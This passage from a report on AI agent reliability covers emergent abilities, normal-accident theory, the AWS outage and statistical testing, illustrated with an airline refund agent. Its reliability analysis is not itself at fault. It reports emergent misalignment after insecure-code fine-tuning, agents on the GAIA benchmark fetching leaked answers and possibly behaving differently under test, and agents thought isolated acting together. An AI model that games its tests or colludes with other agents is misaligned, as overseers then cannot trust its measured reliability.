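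Particular abilities can improve less regularly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance and then rose sharply. On three-digit addition, accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

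Forecasts of a large model's abilities based on smaller models could go badly wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training method might have caused the failure. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without the major changes they had proposed, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its greater size.

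Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
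|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy per token can rise steadily from 50% to 80% while its test score improves little. Going from 90% to 99% then adds 55 points to the score. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a 100-question test, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly gets zero about 91% of the time, the same score as a model with no ability.

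The all-or-nothing score may still be the right one for users. If the agent gets one digit of a customer's account number wrong, the refund does not reach the customer, so the airline gains little from a model that gets nine tokens in ten right. Usefulness does jump, but a developer who tracks accuracy per token can predict the jump.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation themselves. On six tasks, they found that larger models gave the right answer a higher probability even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer where small improvements could compound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a mechanism that could also apply to those questions. A pass-or-fail result can change sharply when a smoothly rising score passes a threshold.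 The paper recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different metric or prompt, whether it appears separately on easy and hard questions, and whether something inside the model changes at the same time.

Some abrupt changes in ability seem to involve changes inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities even with continuous measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that started from different random values. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which parts of its input to connect. Earlier work found that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail at it completely, depending on their starting values, and that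 larger models are more likely to succeed.

This would explain why averages can be predictable when individual abilities are not. Suppose the chance of learning an ability rises smoothly from 20% to 70% as models grow. Researchers who train hundreds of models can forecast the share that will learn it, but a company that trains one large model can't tell in advance whether its model will. Similarly, if a thousand abilities each appear abruptly at different model sizes, their average rises steadily.

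*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task accuracy often follows simple curves in controlled experiments, but in practice noisy metrics and differences in how developers train their models frequently break these trends. The sudden appearance of abilities is thus a pattern researchers have observed, partly because of how they score the tests, and no theorem shows that particular abilities must remain unpredictable.

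### Emergence that would help prediction

Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only when a system forms a new, simpler internal organisation that explains its behaviour without the details of individual weights. Signs of this include compressed internal representations, new basic building blocks and success on different kinds of task. They argue that neither surprise nor a sudden jump in performance is enough. For example, a program may improve abruptly when its author adds the final loop it needs to work, without anything having emerged.

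Krakauer and colleagues' main candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, but others argued that it was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the network uses this representation to choose moves is weak, and that the evidence for emergence in language models is incomplete in general.

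Emergence in their sense would make AI systems easier to predict. If a refund agent's decisions depended on a few internal variables, such as the fare type and the date of cancellation, engineers could study those variables instead of billions of weights.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task, shows how far developers are from such an understanding. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not disclose them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training data said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The model had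 apparently generalised from what the code implied about its author, not just from the code.

This surprise concerns generalisation rather than size. It shows that a developer can't assume a narrow change has only narrow effects, though it doesn't prove that such surprises are unavoidable. If the airline fine-tunes its agent on records in which staff concealed fees, it should also test the agent on questions unrelated to fees.

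### The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a single system with the full range of human mental abilities, is mathematically impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument from four premises:

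1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognition in software.
4. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour.

The first premise describes only part of the field. Rapaport, who works in AI, thinks the field aims to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, by any method. The premise also refers to the brain's functions, which something other than a brain might perform.

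The second premise is plausible, but Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems largely as systems that people can't model predictively. Under that definition, calling the brain complex assumes what the fourth premise is supposed to establish. They add that in such systems averages lose essential information and behaviour depends on a long history. The textbook they cite on complex systems contradicts their conclusion and describes these systems as algorithmic.

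The third premise confuses emulation with simulation. An emulation goes through the same internal steps as the original, while a simulation, as Rapaport uses the word, only has to produce the same results. Two programs can, for example, sort a list by different methods. Language models already write software and hold conversations, although nobody made them by copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport replies that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he denies that it understands what it writes.

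The argument then depends entirely on the fourth premise, for which the book offers no proof comparable to Turing's. It shows at most that known mathematical methods fail, and Rapaport points out that this doesn't rule out new ones. Landgrebe and Smith reply that leading physicists have ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics, which is an appeal to authority.

They also argue that even approximate models must fail because their results deviate exponentially from reality. This seems to be a claim about the growth of errors, though Rapaport takes it as one about computing time. If an error doubles at each step, an initial error of one millionth grows to about 1 in 20 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten steps. This limits long forecasts, but a system with feedback, like the X-29, measures again at every step, so it never has to predict 20 steps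 ahead.

Engineers can build a complex system without predicting its behaviour in detail, although Landgrebe and Smith also assume that they must be able to predict it first. Conway built the Game of Life from a few rules without knowing what most patterns would do. Rapaport notes that people built steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count among the systems that can't be fully analysed mathematically. Developers of language models choose a design and training data, then find out what the model can do.

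Relying on a complex system requires some prediction, but the prediction can be coarse. An insurer can estimate how many crashes its customers will have next year without foreseeing any particular crash. Landgrebe and Smith hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard, the reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't meet that standard either, and Rapaport suggests comparing the total number of serious accidents that self-driving cars and human drivers have instead, since the cars may avoid some kinds of accident and introduce others.

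The impossibility of general AI is therefore not established. Rapaport's objections don't show that anyone will build it, or that it would be reliable.

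## Preventing accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will always produce new kinds of accidents, however well people run them. Insurers can't forecast these from past accidents, as they can with familiar kinds such as crashes. If Perrow was right, an airline that connects its AI agents to its booking, payment and crew systems should expect new kinds of accidents too.

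### Why Perrow called accidents normal

Perrow's argument is about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that parts are connected so directly that a fault in one spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex, but if one department loses its records, the others have time to adjust. A dam is tightly coupled, but it tends to fail in ways that engineers can foresee.

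In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, two or more small faults can combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them. Designers can't check every combination in advance, since a system of 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three. According to Perrow, complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan without delay. He thought no organisation could do both well.

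Added safeguards may not help, because they are also parts that can fail. Suppose a payment system fails badly on one day in 1,000, and a new monitor prevents nine in ten of these failures. That leaves one bad day in 10,000. But if the monitor causes a bad day once every 1,000 days, such as by blocking valid payments, the system will have slightly more bad days than before.

Safeguards can also change how people behave. Workers may leave a problem for someone else to catch, and managers may run the system faster because they believe it has a backup. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes such a case in the space shuttle Challenger, which had two rubber O-rings to seal each joint. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring, but when the first ring failed, it led the second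 to fail too.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

1. At about 4 a.m., the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.
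2. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as intended. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account hosted by a local watchdog group, the pressure was then about 100 pounds per square inch above normal.
3. The valve should have closed about 10 seconds later, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed.
4. Cooling water escaped as steam. No instrument measured the water level above the reactor core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was high.
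5. The staff then made the problem worse. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water because it threatened to fill the pressuriser completely, and they switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating because the pressure had fallen.
6. The water level dropped, and part of the core melted.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The release of radiation was small. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

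The accident fits Perrow's description well. Several minor faults combined, the staff couldn't see what was happening, and the leak came from a safety device. But according to the watchdog group's account, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the staff had noticed the open valve and closed a backup valve, or had left the emergency pumps on. The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* names poor instruments and poor emergency training as root causes, and a plant's owners can improve both.

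Perrow could answer that these improvements prevent a repeat of the last accident but not the next unforeseen combination of failures. Settling that question requires evidence about how often such systems fail, which no single accident can provide.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Some organisations seem to run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and US aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. They found that these organisations had technical expertise, made safety a high priority and constantly attended to small problems. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, whatever their rank. The researchers concluded that the right habits can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought were inevitable.

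The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses can be read as luck or as proof that the defences worked.

They criticise both theories for classifying systems without measuring them. Perrow assigned whole industries to categories, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He put manufacturing among the least risky, but it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, many of which have high accident rates. He put nuclear weapons among the riskiest, yet none had detonated by accident in over 60 years. Perrow acknowledged that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from its accident record, which would make his theory circular.

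The studies of high-reliability organisations have the same weakness. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when crews could usually delay or divert an aircraft. So these organisations don't show that good habits are enough in a tightly coupled system.

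Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Designers list the conditions that must always hold, such as water covering the core, and make a person, a program or a regulator responsible for each. Whoever controls a process relies on a model of its current state, and an accident can happen when that model is wrong, even if every part works as specified. At Three Mile Island, the staff wrongly believed that the valve was closed and the core was covered. Leveson's reasons for thinking that safety is a property of the whole system include growing complexity and the changing relationship between people and automation, according to *System safety* (2018), which discusses her book *Engineering a Safer World*.

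This view offers engineers more ways to prevent accidents than Perrow's does. Leveson and colleagues agree with him that backups have limited value, but they consider removing a hazard more effective and usually cheaper. If an airline's AI agent has no access to the customer database, the airline doesn't need a monitor to stop it from deleting records. The approach still depends on people identifying the hazard, and it doesn't predict how often a system will fail.

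### What the airline record shows

Complexity and tight coupling don't by themselves determine a system's accident rate. Perrow classified aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and they have gained much more software since. But the rate of fatal airline accidents fell by about four fifths between the 1980s and 2014, to one in five million departures.

The record is still compatible with the claim that accidents are inevitable. At that rate, the claim is true for an industry with 30 million departures a year, which can expect six fatal accidents a year and has only a 0.25% chance of a year without one. It is nearly irrelevant to an individual passenger, because someone who takes 100 flights a year for 50 years has a 0.1% chance of being on a flight that has a fatal accident.

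Engineers can use Perrow's theory to decide where to look for problems. If two designs do the same job with the same hazards, the one with more unplanned interactions and less time to respond is probably more dangerous. The theory doesn't predict an accident rate for either. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure complexity and coupling before looking at the accident records. Accidents plausibly become more likely as complexity and coupling increase, but nobody has shown that complex, tightly coupled systems can't be made safe enough to use.

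### A forest planted for the expected sparks

Engineers who make a system safer against known dangers can make it more fragile to others. Carlson and Doyle call this *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) and illustrate it with a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. The goal is to have as many trees as possible left after the fire. If trees are planted densely at random, most of them join into one mass that a single spark can destroy. A design that leaves gaps in the right places keeps over 90% of the grid covered with trees.

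The right places for firebreaks depend on where sparks usually land. In a simpler forest, a forester can divide a strip of 1,000 trees with nine firebreaks, and a spark burns the whole section it lands in. The first 100 trees get 90% of the sparks, and the other 900 get 10%. She puts one firebreak at the border between these two zones and distributes the other eight within them.

| Sections in the first zone | Sections in the second zone | Average loss, usual sparks | Average loss, sparks equally likely anywhere | Largest fire |
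|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 trees | 100 trees | 100 trees |
| 3 | 7 | 43 trees | 119 trees | 129 trees |
| 5 | 5 | 36 trees | 164 trees | 180 trees |

With five sections in each zone, the forester loses the fewest trees as long as the sparks follow the usual pattern. If the pattern changes, she loses more than with evenly spaced firebreaks. A flaw also does more damage, because a single tree left growing in a firebreak between two large sections lets a fire burn 360 trees. Carlson and Doyle found both kinds of fragility in their grid. They suggest accepting a yield somewhat below the maximum in exchange for robustness, as the forester would by choosing three sections in one zone and seven in the other.

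The model also produces a power law, a pattern in which very large fires are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that, in a later version of the model, Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to get this one. The objection doesn't affect the fragility, which follows from where the firebreaks are. But the model is deliberately simple and doesn't prove that every efficient design has a hidden weakness of a given size.

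An airline that tunes its AI agent on data from ordinary months could face the same trade-off. It might assign most of its staff to the kinds of request that usually go wrong and leave too few for a week of storms.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Carlson and Doyle observed in 1999 that computer networks withstand the loss of a line but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a software bug disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and software. The company explains the failure in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

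DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that losing one does no harm.

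The bug was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes happen to act in a particular order.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then began to apply it. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began to delete plans that were much older than its own. At the same time, the first Enactor finally wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia. Its check was by now out of date.
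4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for the database and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours, until 2:20 p.m.

The delay came from the services that depended on the database. AWS's system for managing its physical servers has to renew a lease on each server every few minutes, and renewals had failed during the outage. When the database returned, the system entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse". It had so many leases to renew that they expired before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue.

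For example, suppose a manager can renew 100 leases a minute, works on all requests at once, and loses any request it hasn't finished within ten minutes. If it receives 5,000 requests together, each would take 50 minutes, so it renews none. If an engineer admits only 500 at a time, each batch takes five minutes, and the manager renews all 5,000 in 50 minutes.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, its engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the managing computers at 4:14 a.m., and the leases were restored by 5:28. New servers then started before their network connections were ready. They alternately failed and passed automatic health checks, which removed working capacity from service. Engineers had to switch off this safeguard at 9:36 a.m. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

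Much of this supports Perrow. The Enactors were redundant for resilience, and the race between them could not have happened with only one. The clean-up and the health checks, both meant to keep the service in order, helped cause or prolong the failure. But the outage supports Leveson too. Each Enactor followed its instructions, and the designers had failed to enforce a simple rule against deleting the plan in use. Looser coupling limited the damage where AWS or its customers had built it in. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, and servers that were already running kept running.

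### Errors among organised agents

Companies also connect AI agents to each other, and how they connect them affects how errors spread. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 180 combinations of model, organisation and benchmark, and later added 80 more on two other benchmarks. In "independent" teams, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.

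The best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the text the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how often teams fail. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7%, and independent teams on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often as single agents.

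A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bounds the failure rate of a team of agents. Independent errors add up across agents as they do across the steps of a long task, so if any uncaught error ruins the result, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. Without checking, a team of three agents that each err 10% of the time fails 27.1% of the time. If a lead agent catches 80% of the errors, each agent's rate of uncaught errors falls to 2% and the team's failure rate to 5.9%. Checking can therefore more than offset the errors that extra agents add, provided the checker doesn't share their mistakes.

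The effect of using a team varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the success rate fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with independent teams. The teams had the same total computing budget as the single agent, and on the planning task they used much of it for messages about steps that needed no discussion.

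The study doesn't establish that the spread of errors caused these differences. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect. They also used one amplification figure for each kind of team on all benchmarks, which makes its effect hard to separate from other differences between the teams. On the two added benchmarks, each combination had only 20 tasks, so a single success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones may coordinate differently.

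Any calculation that treats agents as independent needs evidence that they are. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had assumed were isolated from each other acted together.

### An order of work

An airline that wants to run several agents can apply these lessons in four steps.

1. **Map the couplings.** For each agent, engineers list what it needs in order to work and what people need in order to repair it. The refund, rebooking and crew agents may all call the same language model, so one outage would stop all three during a storm. Shared notes and passwords belong on the map too. Dependencies can be easy to miss: in the AWS outage, some users of a data service in every region of the world couldn't log in, because the service relied on a program in Northern Virginia.

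2. **Add slack.** Spare capacity shortens recovery more than one might expect. If staff can handle 100 cases an hour and receive 90, they need 50 hours to clear a backlog of 500. If they receive 70, they need about 17. Slack can also be time, such as a delay before a payment becomes final.

3. **Limit how far a fault can spread.** Suppose an agent pays 500 refunds an hour, averaging €200, and a new version pays them all to the wrong accounts. If staff notice after three hours, the airline has misdirected €300,000. Had it given the new version only 5% of requests on the first day, the figure would be €15,000. Automatic safeguards need limits as well. After the outage, AWS decided to cap how much capacity a failed health check can remove.

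4. **Rehearse recovery.** Staff should practise switching off the agents, working without them and bringing them back with a full queue, since AWS's system for managing its servers collapsed under its backlog after the database had returned. AWS is now building tests of that system's recovery. US nuclear plants, according to NRC, have tested their emergency plans several times a year since Three Mile Island. A rehearsal also shows whether the map is right, because a dependency that nobody listed will stop the exercise instead of the airline.

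## Testing whether a reliability target has been met

Mapping couplings and rehearsing recovery limit the damage when an agent fails, but the airline also needs to know how often the agent will fail. Suppose the airline accepts at most one wrong decision in 1,000 refund requests. It can test the agent on sample requests, and a short calculation shows how many it needs.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, it handles n requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the testers can reject every value of p that would have produced such a good result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

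(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n trials without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate no higher than about 3/n. The airline therefore needs 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the airline needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no other failures.

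The 95% means that an agent that fails more than once in 1,000 requests has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. An airline that keeps trying new versions gives bad agents many chances to pass. If it tests ten versions that each fail once in 1,000 requests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Good agents can also fail the test. One that errs once in 3,000 requests easily meets the target but has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error.

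### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of three requires three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, to test aviation's target of one such failure per billion flight hours. Even a fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take a century to accumulate that many hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would only shorten the average wait to 114 years.

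Testers might instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the last bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target is 16 days. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It could apply to the refund agent, because the airline can simulate a month's requests in an afternoon, but somebody still has to determine whether each decision was right.

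Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about testing and extended it to other evidence, such as redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they judged that those claims would often fall several orders of magnitude short of the reliability real applications required.

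This limits what testers can know, and a system may be more reliable than any test can show. A program that never fails and one that fails once in a billion hours will almost certainly produce the same test record. The limit also applies to people, since no airline could show by testing that a pilot makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours.

There is also no fixed failure rate below which testing stops working. How strong a claim testers can support, and with how much confidence, depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their 1993 paper set a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers often credited it with one. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability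 in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Cheap computing makes it possible to run more tests, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", which judges whether each output is correct, then matter more. If the airline's checker misses half of all wrong refunds, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a claim of at most one failure in 500, instead of one in 1,000. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

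### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

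Companies can learn about more common accidents much sooner. In December 2024 the driverless-car company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had led to two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. At 95% confidence, two claims are compatible with a long-run average of up to 6.3 over that distance, so the data supported a reduction of at least three quarters if the human figure was accurate. Waymo's own researchers later reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than for human drivers, based on 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025.

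These results are good evidence that the cars injured fewer people on the roads they served. The death rate is much less certain. Even 100 million miles without a death would support an upper bound of only three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Extrapolating from injuries to deaths is reasonable if the same kinds of mistake cause both, but the mileage alone can't confirm that they do.

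### What weakens the evidence for AI agents

The rule of three assumes that test requests resemble real ones. If 1% of the airline's 3,000 test requests concern storms, the agent has been tested on only 30 storm requests. Handling all 30 correctly is consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% on such requests. In a week when half of all requests concern storms, the agent could therefore get about one request in 20 wrong.

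An airline can estimate its operational profile from a log of past requests. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend estimating a range for each kind of request instead of a single share. If m of M logged requests are of one kind, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s reflects how much weight the assessor gives to uncertainty before seeing the log. If 10 of 98 logged requests are storm requests and s = 2, the range is 10% to 12%. But the log must cover the conditions that matter. Rabanser and colleagues note that general-purpose agents have no fixed profile, because they may meet any web page, tool or instruction.

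Testers also overstate their evidence when they count repeated runs of one task as separate trials. Suppose the 3,000 runs come from 30 distinct tasks, with 100 runs each. If an agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the 99 repeats add nothing, and the bound is 3/30, or 10%. If repeats are only partly alike, survey statisticians approximate the number of independent trials as

3,000/(1 + 99ρ)

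where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A record with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster. Without other evidence, the cautious figure is 10%. Testing more tasks can lower that figure, but repeating the same tasks can't.

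Tunctürk and colleagues' test of chemical hazard statements had 267 valid runs but covered only nine substances, so it mattered a lot whether they counted runs or substances. GPT-5-mini did not fail once. When they counted every run separately, they estimated its failure rate at between 0.05% and 3.6%. When they counted by substance, the range was 0.4% to 33.5%.

The airline also needs new trials whenever the model or its instructions change, because the 3,000 clean trials tested an agent it no longer uses. The old results still suggest what to expect, but the count of clean trials for the rule of three restarts from zero. An airline that buys access to a model may not know when the supplier changes it.

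Finally, an agent may behave differently if it can tell from its surroundings that it is being tested, or it may find the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes how this could happen in GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. File paths contained the benchmark's name, the agent could open a directory that held the correct answers, and in many cases it went straight to a website that hosted them. The researchers removed the answers and the name and blocked common sites. Running more trials without a failure cannot make up for such a leak, because the bound then applies only to behaviour under test. The airline can reduce the risk by checking a random sample of real requests before the payments go out.

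### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

An agent's success rate leaves out much that its users care about, so Rabanser and colleagues measure four aspects of reliability with twelve metrics:

- Consistency has four metrics, which compare the outcomes of repeated runs, the kinds of action the agent takes, their order and the resources it uses.
- Robustness has three, which measure how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions.
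- Predictability has three. They measure whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and both together.
- Safety has two, which measure how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breaches are.

Outcome consistency is the measure (2p − 1)² from the start of this report. An agent that approves a valid refund in three of five runs has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04 on that task. Four approvals would give 0.36, and either five or none would give 1. With only five runs, chance inflates low scores. An agent that decides by tossing a coin should score 0, but five tosses can never split evenly, so it always scores above 0 and averages 0.2.

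The 15 models ran on GAIA's 165 tasks as well as the 26 airline tasks. Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Princeton University researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Most models handled failed tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail.

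The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm, but it can also hide weaknesses in the three measures it includes. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and scores 0.85 for reliability, but its confidence barely separates its successes from its failures. It scores 0.54 on that measure, where guessing would score 0.5. An airline that wanted the agent to pass doubtful cases to staff would need that figure rather than the average.

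The least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability, because it fails consistently, with an outcome consistency of 0.80, and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. This follows from measuring reliability separately from accuracy, but it also compresses the reliability scale. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by only 16, partly because reliability starts much closer to its maximum. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends somewhat on how the researchers built the score. Their evidence about particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to wording, doesn't have this problem.

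In the blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the last. They think agents that act alone in high-stakes work need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable errors stop mattering. Confirming an accuracy in that range would take between 3,000 and 300,000 independent trials without a failure. A perfect record on all 26 airline tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

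### Evidence besides testing

Proving a part correct, as with the refund cap, gives evidence that it is perfect, not that it fails at some low rate (Littlewood and Strigini). The difference matters over long periods, because a program that fails once in a million requests has only a 0.005% chance of handling ten million without a failure. If engineers are 99% sure that a program is perfect, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many requests it receives.

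A weaker test result is enough when the consequences of failure are limited. If no wrong refund can exceed €200 and the agent fails at most once in 1,000 requests, the average loss is at most €0.20 per request. The airline can compare this with what it would pay staff to do the work, and it doesn't need to prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

Experience with similar systems can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the airline believes, based on past versions, that a new version has a 90% chance of failing once in 10,000 requests and a 10% chance of failing once in 100. After 300 clean trials, the chance that it has the higher failure rate drops to 0.6%. The rule of three alone would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. But the 0.6% figure assumes that no rate between the two is possible, and a version that fails once in 500 requests would also pass 300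 trials more than half the time.

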